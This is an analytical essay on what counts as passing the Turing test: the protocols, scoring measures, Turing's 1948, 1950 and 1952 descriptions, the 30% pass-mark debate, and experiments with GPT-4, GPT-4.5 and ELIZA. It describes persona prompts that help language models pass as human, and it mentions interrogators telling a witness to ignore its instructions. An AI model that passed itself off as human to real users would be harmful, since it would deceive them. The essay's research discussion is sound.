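# What counts as passing the Turing test: five-minute and one-hour versions, chatbot tricks, and the test as a forecasting milestone

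## The test, its parts and how results are counted

In the Turing test, a person tries to tell a machine from a human being through typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. When researchers asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence to forecast when a machine would pass the test, some asked which Turing test the researchers meant. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the researchers told them to consider the one-hour version rather than the five-minute one, because chatbots might reach the required score on the short test without having the ability it is supposed to measure.

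The name "Turing test" covers several tests that differ in length, in who judges and in what counts as a pass, so a machine can pass one and fail another.

### One game

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 online games, some with psychology undergraduates and some with paid participants from the website Prolific. Each game had an interrogator (many authors say "judge"), who asked the questions and gave the verdict, and two witnesses, one a person and one a machine. Both witnesses were instructed to convince the interrogator that they were the human.

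In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing put the interrogator in a separate room and wanted the answers typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. In the online game, the interrogator sees two chat panels side by side, one for each witness, and sends the first message in both. Each party sends one message at a time, with a limit of 300 characters, and neither witness can see the other's conversation. The software briefly delays the machine's replies, depending on the length of the messages, because instant answers would reveal which witness is the machine.

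The conversation stops after five minutes, or sooner if the interrogator presses a button to give an early verdict. The interrogator then picks the witness they believe is human, moves a slider to show how confident they are, and types a reason. Reasons given included "They had a typo" and "can just tell". The interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, and cannot call both human or neither.

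The median length was eight messages, which seems to be a count per conversation, judging by the researchers' comparison with their longer games. If so, a typical interrogator asked each witness about four questions before deciding.

This is a three-party test. In a two-party test the interrogator talks to a single witness, who may be a person or a machine, and says which it is. Two-party tests are easier to organise because a game against a machine needs only one human online.

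### What a version has to settle

Jones and Bergen note that Turing did not say whether the participants should be laypeople or experts, how much they should know about one another beforehand, or what they should gain by doing well. Anyone who runs a test has to settle these questions, and the full written rules that result are the test's protocol.

Two other experiments show how much protocols can differ. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used the two-party format, and each of its 500 participants played one round. In May 2026, researchers in Finland ran a three-party test, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). Each participant was interrogator and witness at the same time, switching between the roles on one screen, and had to say which respondent was human after every question.

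The table sets the choices behind the five-minute games of 2026 beside other choices that a protocol could make.

| Setting | Five-minute games of 2026 | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Three-party | Two-party, as in Jones and Bergen's 2024 test |
| Length | Up to 5 minutes, early verdict allowed | 15 minutes, no early verdict |
| Number of messages | No fixed number; median of 8 | At least three rounds of question and verdict, as in *Cultural Competence in Context* |
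| Interrogators | Undergraduates and paid online participants | Specialists in AI or psychology |
| Human witnesses | The same people, taking turns in both roles | People with no campus or country in common with the interrogator |
| Instructions | Convince the interrogator that you are human | Both witnesses pretend to be women, which parts of Turing's paper suggest |
| Permitted topics | Open conversation | A fixed list of subjects |
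| Number of games | 1,023, or 123 to 254 per machine | A handful |
| Pass mark | Win rate not significantly below 50%, with a check on the judges | 30% |

When the machine is a language model, its instructions are part of what the test measures. Jones and Bergen gave some of their models only the goal of convincing the interrogator and background such as recent news. They gave others a persona prompt, which tells the model what character and style to adopt, in this case an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A report that "GPT-4.5 passed" leaves out the prompt the model was given.

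In a three-party test, the interrogator compares the machine with a human witness, so a bored witness who types one-word answers makes it easier for the machine to pass. Passing can be harder when interrogators and witnesses have a lot in common. The undergraduates, who could quiz each other about campus slang and lunch spots, picked out the human more often than the paid participants did. The researchers suggest that common ground may explain the difference.

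Small clues unrelated to the conversation, or leaks, can also reveal a machine. In an earlier two-party experiment, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), players waited for the software to find them a partner. Machines were always available, so a quick match would have shown that the partner was a machine. The researchers therefore set the wait before a machine game to the average wait for the last five human matches. In the 2026 study, each interrogator was due to meet two machines playing the same slangy young person and might have noticed the resemblance. The preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), reports that the researchers had planned in advance to test whether accuracy rose the second time.

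Whether a machine passes can depend on the number of games as well as the pass mark. Suppose a machine passes if its score is not significantly below 50%. A machine that interrogators pick as the human in 3 of 10 games passes, since pure guessing would produce a score that low or lower about 17% of the time. The same machine, picked in 300 of 1,000 games, clearly fails. A small experiment is therefore easier to pass than a large one. Careless interrogators also make the test easier to pass, because people who choose at random will pick any machine about half the time.

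Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in both of their studies to check whether interrogators could recognize a simple machine. If interrogators cannot reliably spot ELIZA, the experiment is too weak to be informative, and no machine can pass it. If they spot ELIZA but not the language model, that is some evidence that the model can pass. The strength of that evidence depends on whether ELIZA is a demanding enough comparison, and Jones and Bergen conceded in 2024 that a critic could always ask for a harder one.

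### Three ways to report a score

Researchers report results as the share of judges fooled, as interrogator accuracy, or as a win rate. Jones and Bergen used "pass rate" in 2024 for how often interrogators called a single witness human, and in 2026 for how often interrogators picked the machine over a person as the human, so the term is best avoided.

In a three-party test the three measures come down to one number. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Interrogator accuracy is the share in which the interrogator picks the real human. Every game ends in one or the other, so

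win rate = 100% − interrogator accuracy,

and the share of judges fooled is just the win rate under another name. Interrogators picked ELIZA in 31 of its 133 five-minute games in the 2026 study. That is a win rate of 23% and an accuracy of 77%.

Turing's best-known figure comes from his prediction that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would correctly tell the machine from the person at most 70% of the time. Accuracy of 70% is a win rate of 30% for the machine. A machine that interrogators cannot tell from a person scores 50%, because they are guessing between two witnesses. A 30% win rate is a much weaker result, since interrogators still identify the machine in seven games out of ten.

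With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% in the five-minute games. Strictly speaking, a score that far above 50% is not indistinguishability, because the interrogators were responding to some real difference between the witnesses and misreading it. Reversing every verdict would have given the right answer 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger, so a machine may simply match interrogators' expectations better than most people do. Either way, increases in the win rate above 50% are further evidence that a machine can deceive, but not that it is just like a person.

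Two-party tests need more care, because a machine's score depends partly on how readily interrogators judge anyone to be human. An interrogator who calls everybody human would give every machine 100%, and one who calls everybody a machine would give every machine 0%, though neither can tell people from machines. The machine's score therefore needs to be compared with how often interrogators judge real people to be human. In the 2024 test, they judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time.

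That figure is well below 100% because people who know that machines can chat well start to suspect each other. One interrogator was completely sure that a human witness was an AI, explaining, "Long time for responses, wouldn't tell me a specific place they grew up."

With both figures one can work out accuracy. If half the witnesses are human and half are machines, then

accuracy = (share of humans judged human + share of machines judged machine) ÷ 2.

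For GPT-4, the interrogators' average accuracy is (67 + 46) ÷ 2, or 56.5%, somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. The next table keeps the machine's 54% fixed and changes only how often interrogators recognise real people. Apart from the 67%, the human figures are invented for illustration.

| Machines judged human | Humans judged human | Accuracy with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|
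| 54% | 95% | 70.5% |
| 54% | 67% | 56.5% |
| 54% | 54% | 50% |
| 54% | 40% | 43% |

So a score of 54% can mean either that interrogators detect the machine fairly well or that they judge it to be human more often than they do real people.

The mix of witnesses also affects overall accuracy. With nine machines to every human, the interrogators of 2024 would have been right only 48% of the time, even with the same judgements of each kind of witness. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a much larger experiment, a two-party game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of the games against bots, so the bots fooled them 40% of the time. Players must have done better than 68% with human partners, but calculating the exact figure requires knowing how many partners were human.

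Some authors took a 30% pass mark from Turing's prediction and applied it to two-party tests. With equal numbers of humans and machines in such a test, 70% accuracy means that interrogators take the machine for human 30% of the time only if they also recognise 70% of real people. If they recognise every real person, the same accuracy means that they take the machine for human 60% of the time. If they recognise only 67% of people, as in 2024, the figure is 27%.

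A two-party result can be turned into a three-party win rate only by assuming that interrogators judge each witness separately and toss a coin when both seem human or both seem to be machines. The win rate is then 50% plus half the difference between the share of verdicts that called the machine human and the share that called the human witnesses human. For GPT-4, this is 50 + (54 − 67) ÷ 2, or 43.5%. That is probably too high, because real interrogators compare the witnesses, which Jones and Bergen expect to make the three-party test harder for the machine.

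Giunti (2026), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, describes the underlying difference in terms of probability. The verdicts on the human and the machine are correlated in the three-party test, because picking one witness as the human settles the verdict on the other. They are uncorrelated in the two-party test, where the judge reaches each verdict in a separate conversation. An earlier version of the paper, *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, distinguishes an absolute criterion for passing, a 50% identification rate in the three-party format, from relative criteria, which measure how close the machine comes to human performance. A relative criterion compares GPT-4's 2024 score of 54% with the humans' 67%, and gives the 50% line no special significance.

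Even a figure from a proper three-party test can mislead when it averages over different machines. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games to test automatic detectors, and also calculated how accurate the original human interrogators had been on them. Their overall accuracy was 54.6%, slightly above chance, but it was 68.5% when the machine had no persona prompt and 39.9% when it had one. The machines' win rates were therefore about 32% without a persona prompt and 60% with one. The overall figure implies a win rate of about 45%, but there may have been no machine in the experiment that scored close to that.

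## What Turing wrote about time, judges and passing

Turing described the test three times, in 1948, 1950 and 1952, and changed the format or the judges each time. He never set a time limit. The closest he came to setting a pass mark was to compare the machine with a man playing a different game. The familiar figures of five minutes and 70% come from a prediction in the 1950 paper, and people still disagree about whether he also meant them as the rules of a test.

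### Chess against a hidden opponent, 1948

In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing proposed an experiment with three men and a game of chess. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes his description in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. One man, C, plays against an opponent in another room, who is either a second man, A, or a "paper machine". A paper machine is a set of rules that a person works through by hand, in this case a third man, B. Paper machines were the only computers freely available at the time. Turing wanted B to be both a mathematician and a chess player so that he could work fairly fast. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had, and said he had done a less tidy version of the experiment himself.

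C faces one opponent at a time, so this is a two-party test in which chess moves replace conversation. It lasts as long as a game of chess. Turing didn't specify how many games to play or what score would count as success.

Turing was more particular about the judge, C. He specified that A and C should both be "rather poor chess players". Just before describing the experiment, he wrote that two people could disagree about whether the same object was intelligent because one of them had found out the rules of its behaviour. A strong player might well work out the paper machine's rules from its moves, so the result depends partly on how little C knows. Turing chose unskilled judges again later, with an "average interrogator" in his 1950 forecast and a jury of non-experts in 1952.

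### The man, the woman and the machine, 1950

The 1950 paper opens with a guessing game that involves no machine. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. In Turing's example, he might answer a question about his hair by saying that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same.

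Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman, and offered this as part of his replacement for the question of whether machines can think. It amounts to a pass mark. Play both games many times and count the wrong verdicts in each. The machine does well if

share of wrong verdicts with the machine ≥ share of wrong verdicts with the man.

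Turing did not say how often men succeed, so somebody has to play the man-and-woman game to find out what score the machine needs. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports such games, played by people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Interrogators identified the man in 16 of 37 games, or 43%, so the men fooled them 57% of the time. When the language model GPT-4-Turbo tried to pass as a human in another 37 games, interrogators were right 97% of the time, so the model fell far short of the men's success rate.

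The 43% is an imprecise benchmark, because with 37 games its 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 60%. It did not differ significantly from 50%, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that later experimenters could skip the man-and-woman game and use 50% instead.

Turing allowed a wide range of subjects. His sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. Witnesses may brag about their charms, strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. In the sample, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before giving the sum, which is wrong by 100. That pause would take up a tenth of a five-minute conversation.

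Turing was vaguer about the judges. He imagined using "a number of interrogators" and compiling statistics, but didn't say how many interrogators or games. He had no plans to run the experiment at once, since he was asking whether imaginable computers, rather than those of 1950, would do well.

The paper also contains a one-witness version, which commentators tend to overlook. Turing says people already use the game without the human competitor in the *viva voce*, or oral examination, to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the interrogator asks a sonnet writer why the poem compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The witness answers that "spring" would not scan, so the interrogator tries a winter's day, then Christmas, then Mr Pickwick. Turing thought that a machine whose answers were this "satisfactory and sustained"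 would be hard to dismiss as an easy contrivance, but he did not say how long it would have to sustain them.

### A jury and one witness, 1952

Turing changed the rules again in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a radio discussion that the BBC broadcast that January. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite led the discussion, which also included the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson.

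In this version, a jury replaces the lone interrogator and questions a single witness. Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness really is a man, so a jury that always answered "machine" would sometimes be wrong. The jurors should not be experts on machines. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing suggested calling machines that pass the test "Grade A", to avoid assuming that they think.

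Turing did not specify what proportion of the jury counts as "considerable", and Temtsin and colleagues point out that he left this version without a benchmark. His 1950 test compared the machine with a man pretending to be a woman. The jury version has no such comparison, so a two-party score is hard to interpret.

According to Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the jury in the discussion may ask anything, and its questions, like those in a law court, need not really be questions. The machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. Proudfoot takes this to include pretending to be a foreigner who knows little of the local culture. If she is right, a machine that adopts a character to excuse its mistakes is following Turing's rules, though its success may show little.

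When Newman asked about a test with "no questions barred", Turing replied that a machine would not stand any chance for at least 100 years.

### Is 30% a pass mark?

Turing had sounded more hopeful two years earlier, in the 1950 paper. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a "70 per cent" chance of being right after "five minutes of questioning". The paper has no other figures for the length of a conversation or the accuracy of interrogators.

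In *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, Shah and Warwick (2010) treat Turing's forecast as a standard for passing. They report that no machine in the three-party final of a 2008 contest reached "Turing's 30 per cent pass rate". The organisers of a 2014 event at the Royal Society relied on the same forecast when they announced that a chatbot had passed.

The argument for this reading goes roughly as follows.

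1. Turing's question is whether a digital computer can play the imitation game satisfactorily.
2. The forecast is his answer to that question.
3. A machine that does what he forecast therefore plays satisfactorily, and passes.

The first premise is plainly right, since Turing puts the question in almost those words.

The second has better support than its critics usually allow. Turing introduces the forecast as his view on "the more accurate form of the question", the one about the game. The forecast assumes a computer that can store about a billion binary digits. Later in the paper he says he would be surprised if satisfactory play needed more than that, at least against a blind man, where the machine could presumably do without a store of visual memories. He also estimates that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might do the job. In 1950, then, Turing seems to have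 thought that satisfactory play was possible by about 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also describes him as expecting computers to do well before too long.

The third step is the weak one, because predicting a score does not make it the pass mark. Turing had already said he would compare the machine with a man in the man-and-woman game. A machine that fools interrogators 30% of the time meets that standard only if men fool them 30% of the time or less. It would fall well short of the Canterbury men, who fooled interrogators 57% of the time.

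Turing comes closest to treating his forecast as a test in its own right when he says that the only really satisfactory support for his view will come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". He then asks what steps to take now if the experiment is to be "successful". A defender of the 30% mark could cite this passage, but the experiment would support only Turing's forecast. If interrogators were right 70% of the time, he would have predicted well, and whether the machine played as well as the man would still be an open question.

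On the other side, Temtsin and colleagues say the 2014 announcement was based on misreading a prediction as a scoring rule. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, writing in *Science*, also reads the sentence as a forecast, and the rules of Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's bet on the test required much longer interviews. The argument for this reading is that Turing's standard was the comparison with the man, he fixed no length, the forecast describes only partial success, and he thought full success was much further away.

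Turing's text directly supports the first two parts. The wording of his forecast supports the third, since interrogators would still catch the machine in most games. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* fairly criticizes Turing for not specifying the number of judges, their qualifications or the length of the test. But it overstates his forecast when it says he predicted that "most people, most of the time" would be unable to tell the machine from a human being.

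The fourth part relies on the radio discussion, and the evidence for it is mixed. If 30% in five minutes were the pass mark, Turing would have expected a pass by about 2000 when he wrote in 1950, but not before 2052 when he spoke in 1952. The two dates are compatible if the earlier one is a forecast of partial success. IEEE Spectrum goes further and calls it a myth that he predicted a pass for around the turn of the century. But he may have changed his mind. Shah and Warwick describe the hundred years as a "modified prediction", and nothing in the published exchange rules that out. Nor does "no questions barred" obviously describe a harder game than the 1950 one, which also allowed questions on almost any subject.

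The jury rule gives some support to those who treat 30% as the pass mark, since three jurors in ten might well be a "considerable proportion" and Turing did not ask for half. But he was describing a jury questioning one witness, and he did not set a five-minute limit.

On balance, the forecast reading is right about the pass mark, because Turing stated a different standard and never said that 30% would meet it. The further claim, that he did not expect machines to succeed by about 2000, is less certain. His estimates of storage and programming time suggest that in 1950 he did expect them to.

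### Does the machine have to pretend to be a woman?

Turing does not state explicitly who the other witness is when the machine takes the man's part. He says only that the machine takes part A "in this game", and the game he has just described has a woman as the other player. Proudfoot reports that two philosophers, Susan Sterrett and Saul Traiger, distinguish a literal reading on which the woman stays. On that reading, the machine has the same task as the man, to get the interrogator to identify it as the woman.

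Jack Copeland, who edited a 2004 collection of Turing's writings, argues in his introduction to Turing's paper that a test of impersonating a woman is "rather unlikely" to be what Turing intended. A few pages after first describing the game, Turing describes it again with "the part of B being taken by a man", which leaves no woman for the machine to compete with. In a 1951 radio talk he wrote of whether a computer could "imitate a brain", and in 1952 he said that the machine has to "pretend to be a man". Copeland's view seems right, particularly as Turing often writes "man" where he means any human being, though the literal reading does fit the paper's opening pages.

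Copeland still considers the man-and-woman game relevant, unlike Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, because it supplies the score that the machine has to match. The two readings can therefore lead to the same score while requiring the machine to do different things.

| Reading | What the machine must do | Highest interrogator accuracy that still counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast as pass mark | Be taken for the human | 70%, after five minutes |
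| Copeland | Be taken for the human as often as a man is taken for the woman | 43%, with the Canterbury men |
| Literal | Be taken for the woman as often as a man is | 43%, with the Canterbury men |
| Chance level | Be taken for the human half the time | 50% |

The literal reading has one clear advantage. The man and the machine attempt the same impersonation, so their scores can be compared directly. On Copeland's reading, the man has to hide his sex and the machine has to hide that it is a machine. These tasks may differ greatly in difficulty, so it is not obvious why equal scores should mean anything.

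But a machine that has to seem like a woman may face an easier test in another respect. If the interrogator still thinks the task is to tell a man from a woman, many of the questions will be about hair and clothes, and few will be meant to find out whether the witness is human.

Under both readings, the pass mark also depends on how well the men play. If the experimenters recruit men who fool the interrogator in only 10 games out of 100, a machine could pass with a score of 10%, far below the 30% in Turing's forecast. If they recruit men who succeed in 60 games out of 100, the machine needs 60%. Turing did not say how to choose the men. A fixed mark of 50% avoids the problem but drops the comparison he proposed.

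### The one-hour test

The 2009 survey described the five-minute and one-hour tests as if both were established versions. The five minutes come from a sentence of Turing's, but the hour does not. His chess experiment has no time limit, his 1950 paper has no hour-long game, and the published accounts of his jury rules mention no length. Temtsin and colleagues, who tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as they could, set no time limit on their games because he had not specified one.

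An hour comes up in the 1952 discussion in connection with chess. Newman remarked that it would take only "an hour or two" to write a program that analysed every possible game, if nobody minded the machine taking thousands of millions of years to run it. Turing answered that this "time factor" would involve all the real technical difficulty. They were discussing how long a machine needs to compute an answer, not how long a judge should ask questions, and the one-hour test is a later convention.

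## What a pass can show, and how the rules change it

Turing left most of the rules open, and people who fill them in differently end up with evidence for different things. They use a pass to support at least four claims:

1. The machine briefly fooled an ordinary person.
2. The machine can stand in for a person in casual chat.
3. The machine is humanlike in style.
4. The machine has human-level ability in everything an examiner can test in writing.

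One game is enough to support the first claim, which hardly goes beyond the result itself. But one game provides almost no evidence for anything else. Shieber (2004), introducing a collection of papers on the test, points out that the interrogator would have to reject one witness even if both were human, so anybody can lose a single game.

Showing that a machine can stand in for a person takes many games and a comparison with real people. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* argues that the test fundamentally measures this "substitutability". A machine that passes should fool people more easily outside the experiment, because interrogators know that one of the witnesses is a machine, while most people chatting online suspect nothing. But the result covers only short chats between strangers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a review of work on AI copies of individual people, notes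 that such tests show that a machine can seem human in a generic way, not that it could pass as a particular person.

Style, meaning things like wording, tone, spelling and the length of answers, can be completely unrelated to ability. In the five-minute games, the language model GPT-4o, without a persona prompt, won 27 of 125 games (22%), slightly below ELIZA's 23%. GPT-4o can translate a poem or explain a tax rule, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's own words back into questions. Using the win rate to measure ability would mean ranking the two about equal.

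### Conversation or examination

The researchers who ran the 2009 survey recommended the one-hour test, but they still seem to have had small talk in mind. AI Impacts quotes their remark that Nobel-level science might take machines much longer than holding "a social conversation, as in the Turing Test". AI Impacts contrasts this with a general test of any human capabilities an observer can detect through writing. People call both the Turing test, but a machine could chat well about the weekend long before it could answer a chemist's questions about chemistry.

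Turing's paper mostly describes an examination in which the interrogator can ask about almost any subject. Shieber considers this openness crucial because it lets the interrogator draw on any area of human experience.

The rules let interrogators ask anything, but in the five-minute games they mostly kept to social conversation. According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

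The two tests also reward different answers. A correct answer helps a candidate in an examination, but in the imitation game it may give the machine away. Some of the interrogators' most accurate verdicts were those in which they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something. Declining a task can also be a good move in the game, though it would earn no marks in an exam. When the interrogator in Turing's sample dialogue asks for a sonnet, the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry."

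Even a pass with difficult questions may be weak evidence of ability, because if the human witness can't balance a chemical equation, the machine can plead ignorance too. To support a claim of human-level ability, the experimenter needs human witnesses who can do the tasks and interrogators who insist that both witnesses attempt them.

### Format and human witnesses

The two-party format is closer to ordinary life, where someone chatting with a stranger has no second stranger to compare them with. It is therefore a good way to test whether a machine can stand in for a person, provided the experimenter also measures how often interrogators recognise real people. The three-party format gives stronger evidence about style, because the interrogator compares the machine directly with a real person.

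In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested the same small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, under two sets of rules. In the simple test, each participant chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the enhanced test, each participant spent five minutes with a machine and a person. The researchers screened out inattentive people with a short quiz and paid both humans a 50-cent bonus if the interrogator identified the machine. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

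| Model's instructions | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| No persona prompt | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Persona prompt | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

With the persona prompt, the model fooled 56% of participants under the simple rules and won 29% of games under the enhanced ones. With a pass mark of 50%, it would pass only under the simple rules.

Rahimov and colleagues changed the length, format, payment and instructions all at once, so their results can't show which change mattered. The columns also measure slightly different things, because the partner in the simple test was always a machine. Participants didn't know this, but suspicion alone could raise their scores in that test and not in the enhanced one. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the rules as a whole can determine whether a model passes.

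The shared bonus gave the human witness a reason to help the interrogator, as the woman does in Turing's original game. Bored witnesses can change the result a good deal. Suppose a machine wins 30% of its games against people who try and 80% against people who barely reply. If a third of the human witnesses barely reply, the machine's win rate rises from 30% to about 47%, although the machine is no better.

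Rahimov and colleagues report that some people in the two-minute game with 1.5 million players deliberately answered as they thought an AI would. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, describe judges at a chatbot contest who took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative and well-constructed paragraphs. Witnesses like these make a machine look more human by comparison, so a pass is weaker evidence about the machine's style or ability.

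### Judges, rewards and topics

Lay judges are the right choice for testing whether a machine can fool ordinary people. To support claims about style or ability, the experimenter should choose judges who know what to look for. Hayes and Ford complain that the imitation game has no rules about the judge, even though the outcome depends heavily on how clever and knowledgeable the judge is.

It is less clear who counts as an expert. *Identity from the Outside* reports that experienced judges and those familiar with language models are better at detecting them. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowing about language models nor using chatbots often had a consistent effect across their two groups. But using a chatbot every day doesn't train someone to expose one. Interrogators in their games did best when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or told it to ignore its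 instructions, but few did either. A judge who knew that these methods work might do much better than someone who just uses a chatbot every day.

All judges need to be able to ask questions. According to *Identity from the Outside*, people who judged without taking part in the conversation did worse than chance. A pass judged by passive readers is therefore weak evidence about how a machine would do under questioning.

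Payment matters in a similar way. Jones and Bergen gave students course credit and paid the Prolific participants a flat $13.75, so interrogators earned nothing extra for being right. They suggest that higher stakes might make people more discriminating. A reward for accuracy would make a pass stronger evidence of humanlike style, and also of ability if it led interrogators to ask harder questions. It is less useful for learning how a machine would do in casual chat, where there is no such reward. Rahimov and colleagues also admit that money may encourage people to guess strategically.

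Restricting the topics does the most to weaken claims about general ability. At the first Loebner Prize contest, a Turing test competition for chatbots held in Boston in 1991, the organisers limited the conversations to party topics because the programs were not very advanced (Bawagan 2021, Physics World). A program that passed under those rules would have shown that it could chat about those topics. If an experimenter restricted the questions to organic chemistry instead, a pass would be good evidence of ability in chemistry, as long as the human witness was a chemist, but almost no evidence that the machine could chat at a party.

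### Where to put the pass mark

A pass mark of 50% is much closer to what people mean by humanlike than a pass mark of 30%. Jones and Bergen's rule falls somewhere between the two because it requires only that the win rate not be significantly below 50%, a requirement that is easier to meet in a small experiment.

Suppose three machines each win 36% of the time. By the usual convention, a machine's win rate is significantly below 50% if judges guessing at random would give it so few wins less than 5% of the time.

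| Wins | Chance of so few wins by guessing | Pass mark of 30% | Not significantly below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 100 | 0.3% | Pass | Fail |
| 18 of 50 | 3.2% | Pass | Fail |
| 9 of 25 | 11.5% | Pass | Pass |

The machine with 9 wins passes the second rule only because it played so few games. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 55%, which includes 50% but also results far worse than Turing's forecast. For the machine with 36 wins, the interval is about 27% to 46%. Even its success against the 30% mark could be luck, since a machine whose true win rate was exactly 30% would win 36 or more games out of 100 about 12% of the time.

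In the five-minute games, GPT-4.5 without a persona prompt won 32 of its 76 games against Prolific participants, or 42%, which was not significantly below 50%. With the same share of wins in twice as many games, it would have failed. It failed with the undergraduates, winning 18 of 65 games. Jones and Bergen sensibly concluded that it had not robustly passed.

A better rule would make the experimenter show that the machine's win rate is close to 50%, instead of letting the machine pass when there is too little evidence to show otherwise. The experimenter could decide beforehand that 45% is close enough, and require the results to rule out anything lower at the usual 5% significance level. A machine that won exactly half its games would then need to play nearly 300 to pass. With only 25 games, a machine would have to win at least 16, so small experiments would rightly become harder to pass.

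Rahimov and colleagues argue that a score above 50% indicates a badly run experiment, because a machine should never outperform humans at seeming human. That doesn't follow, since interrogators can misread a real difference between the witnesses even in a well-run experiment.

### Including a chatbot that should fail

If a machine passes whenever judges can't tell it from a human, it will also pass when they aren't trying. If every interrogator tossed a coin, every machine would score about 50%, however many games were played. An experiment therefore needs to include a machine that attentive judges should recognise, such as ELIZA. Its low score is evidence that the judges, the human witnesses and the software work well enough to reveal at least a large difference.

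ELIZA's score also gives a rough estimate of how often interrogators guessed. If attentive interrogators always spot ELIZA and everyone else guesses, ELIZA wins half of the guessed games, so its 23% win rate would mean that interrogators guessed in 46% of games. If they guessed equally often when facing GPT-4.5 without a persona prompt, guesses would account for 23 points of its 36% win rate. In the remaining 54% of games, attentive interrogators would have picked the model only 24% of the time (13 of every 54 games).

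The true rate of guessing was probably lower. Some interrogators had a reason for choosing ELIZA, such as not expecting an AI to be so rude. If 46% of games were guesses, attentive interrogators would have had to pick GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt about 93% of the time for it to reach 73% overall, which seems implausibly high.

Rahimov and colleagues cite the number of people ELIZA fooled as a sign that the test environment was poor. They have a point, because judges who mistake ELIZA for a human in almost a quarter of games may well overlook subtler differences. But ELIZA still scored far enough below 50% to rule out that all the judges were guessing.

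### Is the test too easy?

Hayes and Ford compare the Turing test to a mistake psychology students learn to avoid, which is designing an experiment to detect nothing. When a judge finds no difference between the machine and the person, either the machine is intelligent or the judge failed to ask the right questions. To tell which, one would need to know the right questions, and that would require an account of intelligence, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

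Experiments can address part of this problem. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges fail because human and machine texts are alike or because the judges miss the differences. They collected written answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges saw one human and one machine answer about the same story and had to pick out the human's or, in another version of the task, the machine's. More than 3,800 people served as judges, and the researchers gave the same task to the language models.

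The researchers scored judges on a scale where zero means no ability to tell human answers from AI ones. People trying to pick the human answer scored 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.01 when it compared answers from its own model generation with people's. Even a simple statistical model, using features such as length, typos and punctuation, separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy.

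People performed close to chance, although the texts contained plenty of clues. This strongly supports the objection that judges are fallible, at least when they read isolated answers. Zhao and colleagues' judges could not ask follow-up questions, so the results may not carry over to a live test.

How much this matters depends on the claim. It doesn't undermine the claim that a machine can fool people, since the people it has to fool are fallible too, but it is a serious objection to the claim that the machine's style is the same as a person's. Clues like these are mostly irrelevant to ability, because a machine may reason well or badly whether or not its punctuation gives it away.

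Jones and Bergen reply that a machine can't win a three-party test by simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person in each game it wins. They are right about a machine that merely avoids obvious mistakes. But GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when the researchers gave it a persona prompt. The prompt did not make the underlying model any more capable, so most of the increase must come from how the model presented itself.

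They also call the question of whether to credit the model or its prompt "a distinction without a difference". They are right about the claim that a machine can stand in for a person, since anyone using the model can write such a prompt. But the distinction matters for the claim about ability, because a change in the model's manner can double its score.

### Is it too hard?

An intelligent machine might still fail, because it has to lie about what it is and hide anything it does better than people. Turing raised a version of this objection and called it "a very strong one". He observed that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once, and suggested that machines might likewise think in ways very different from ours.

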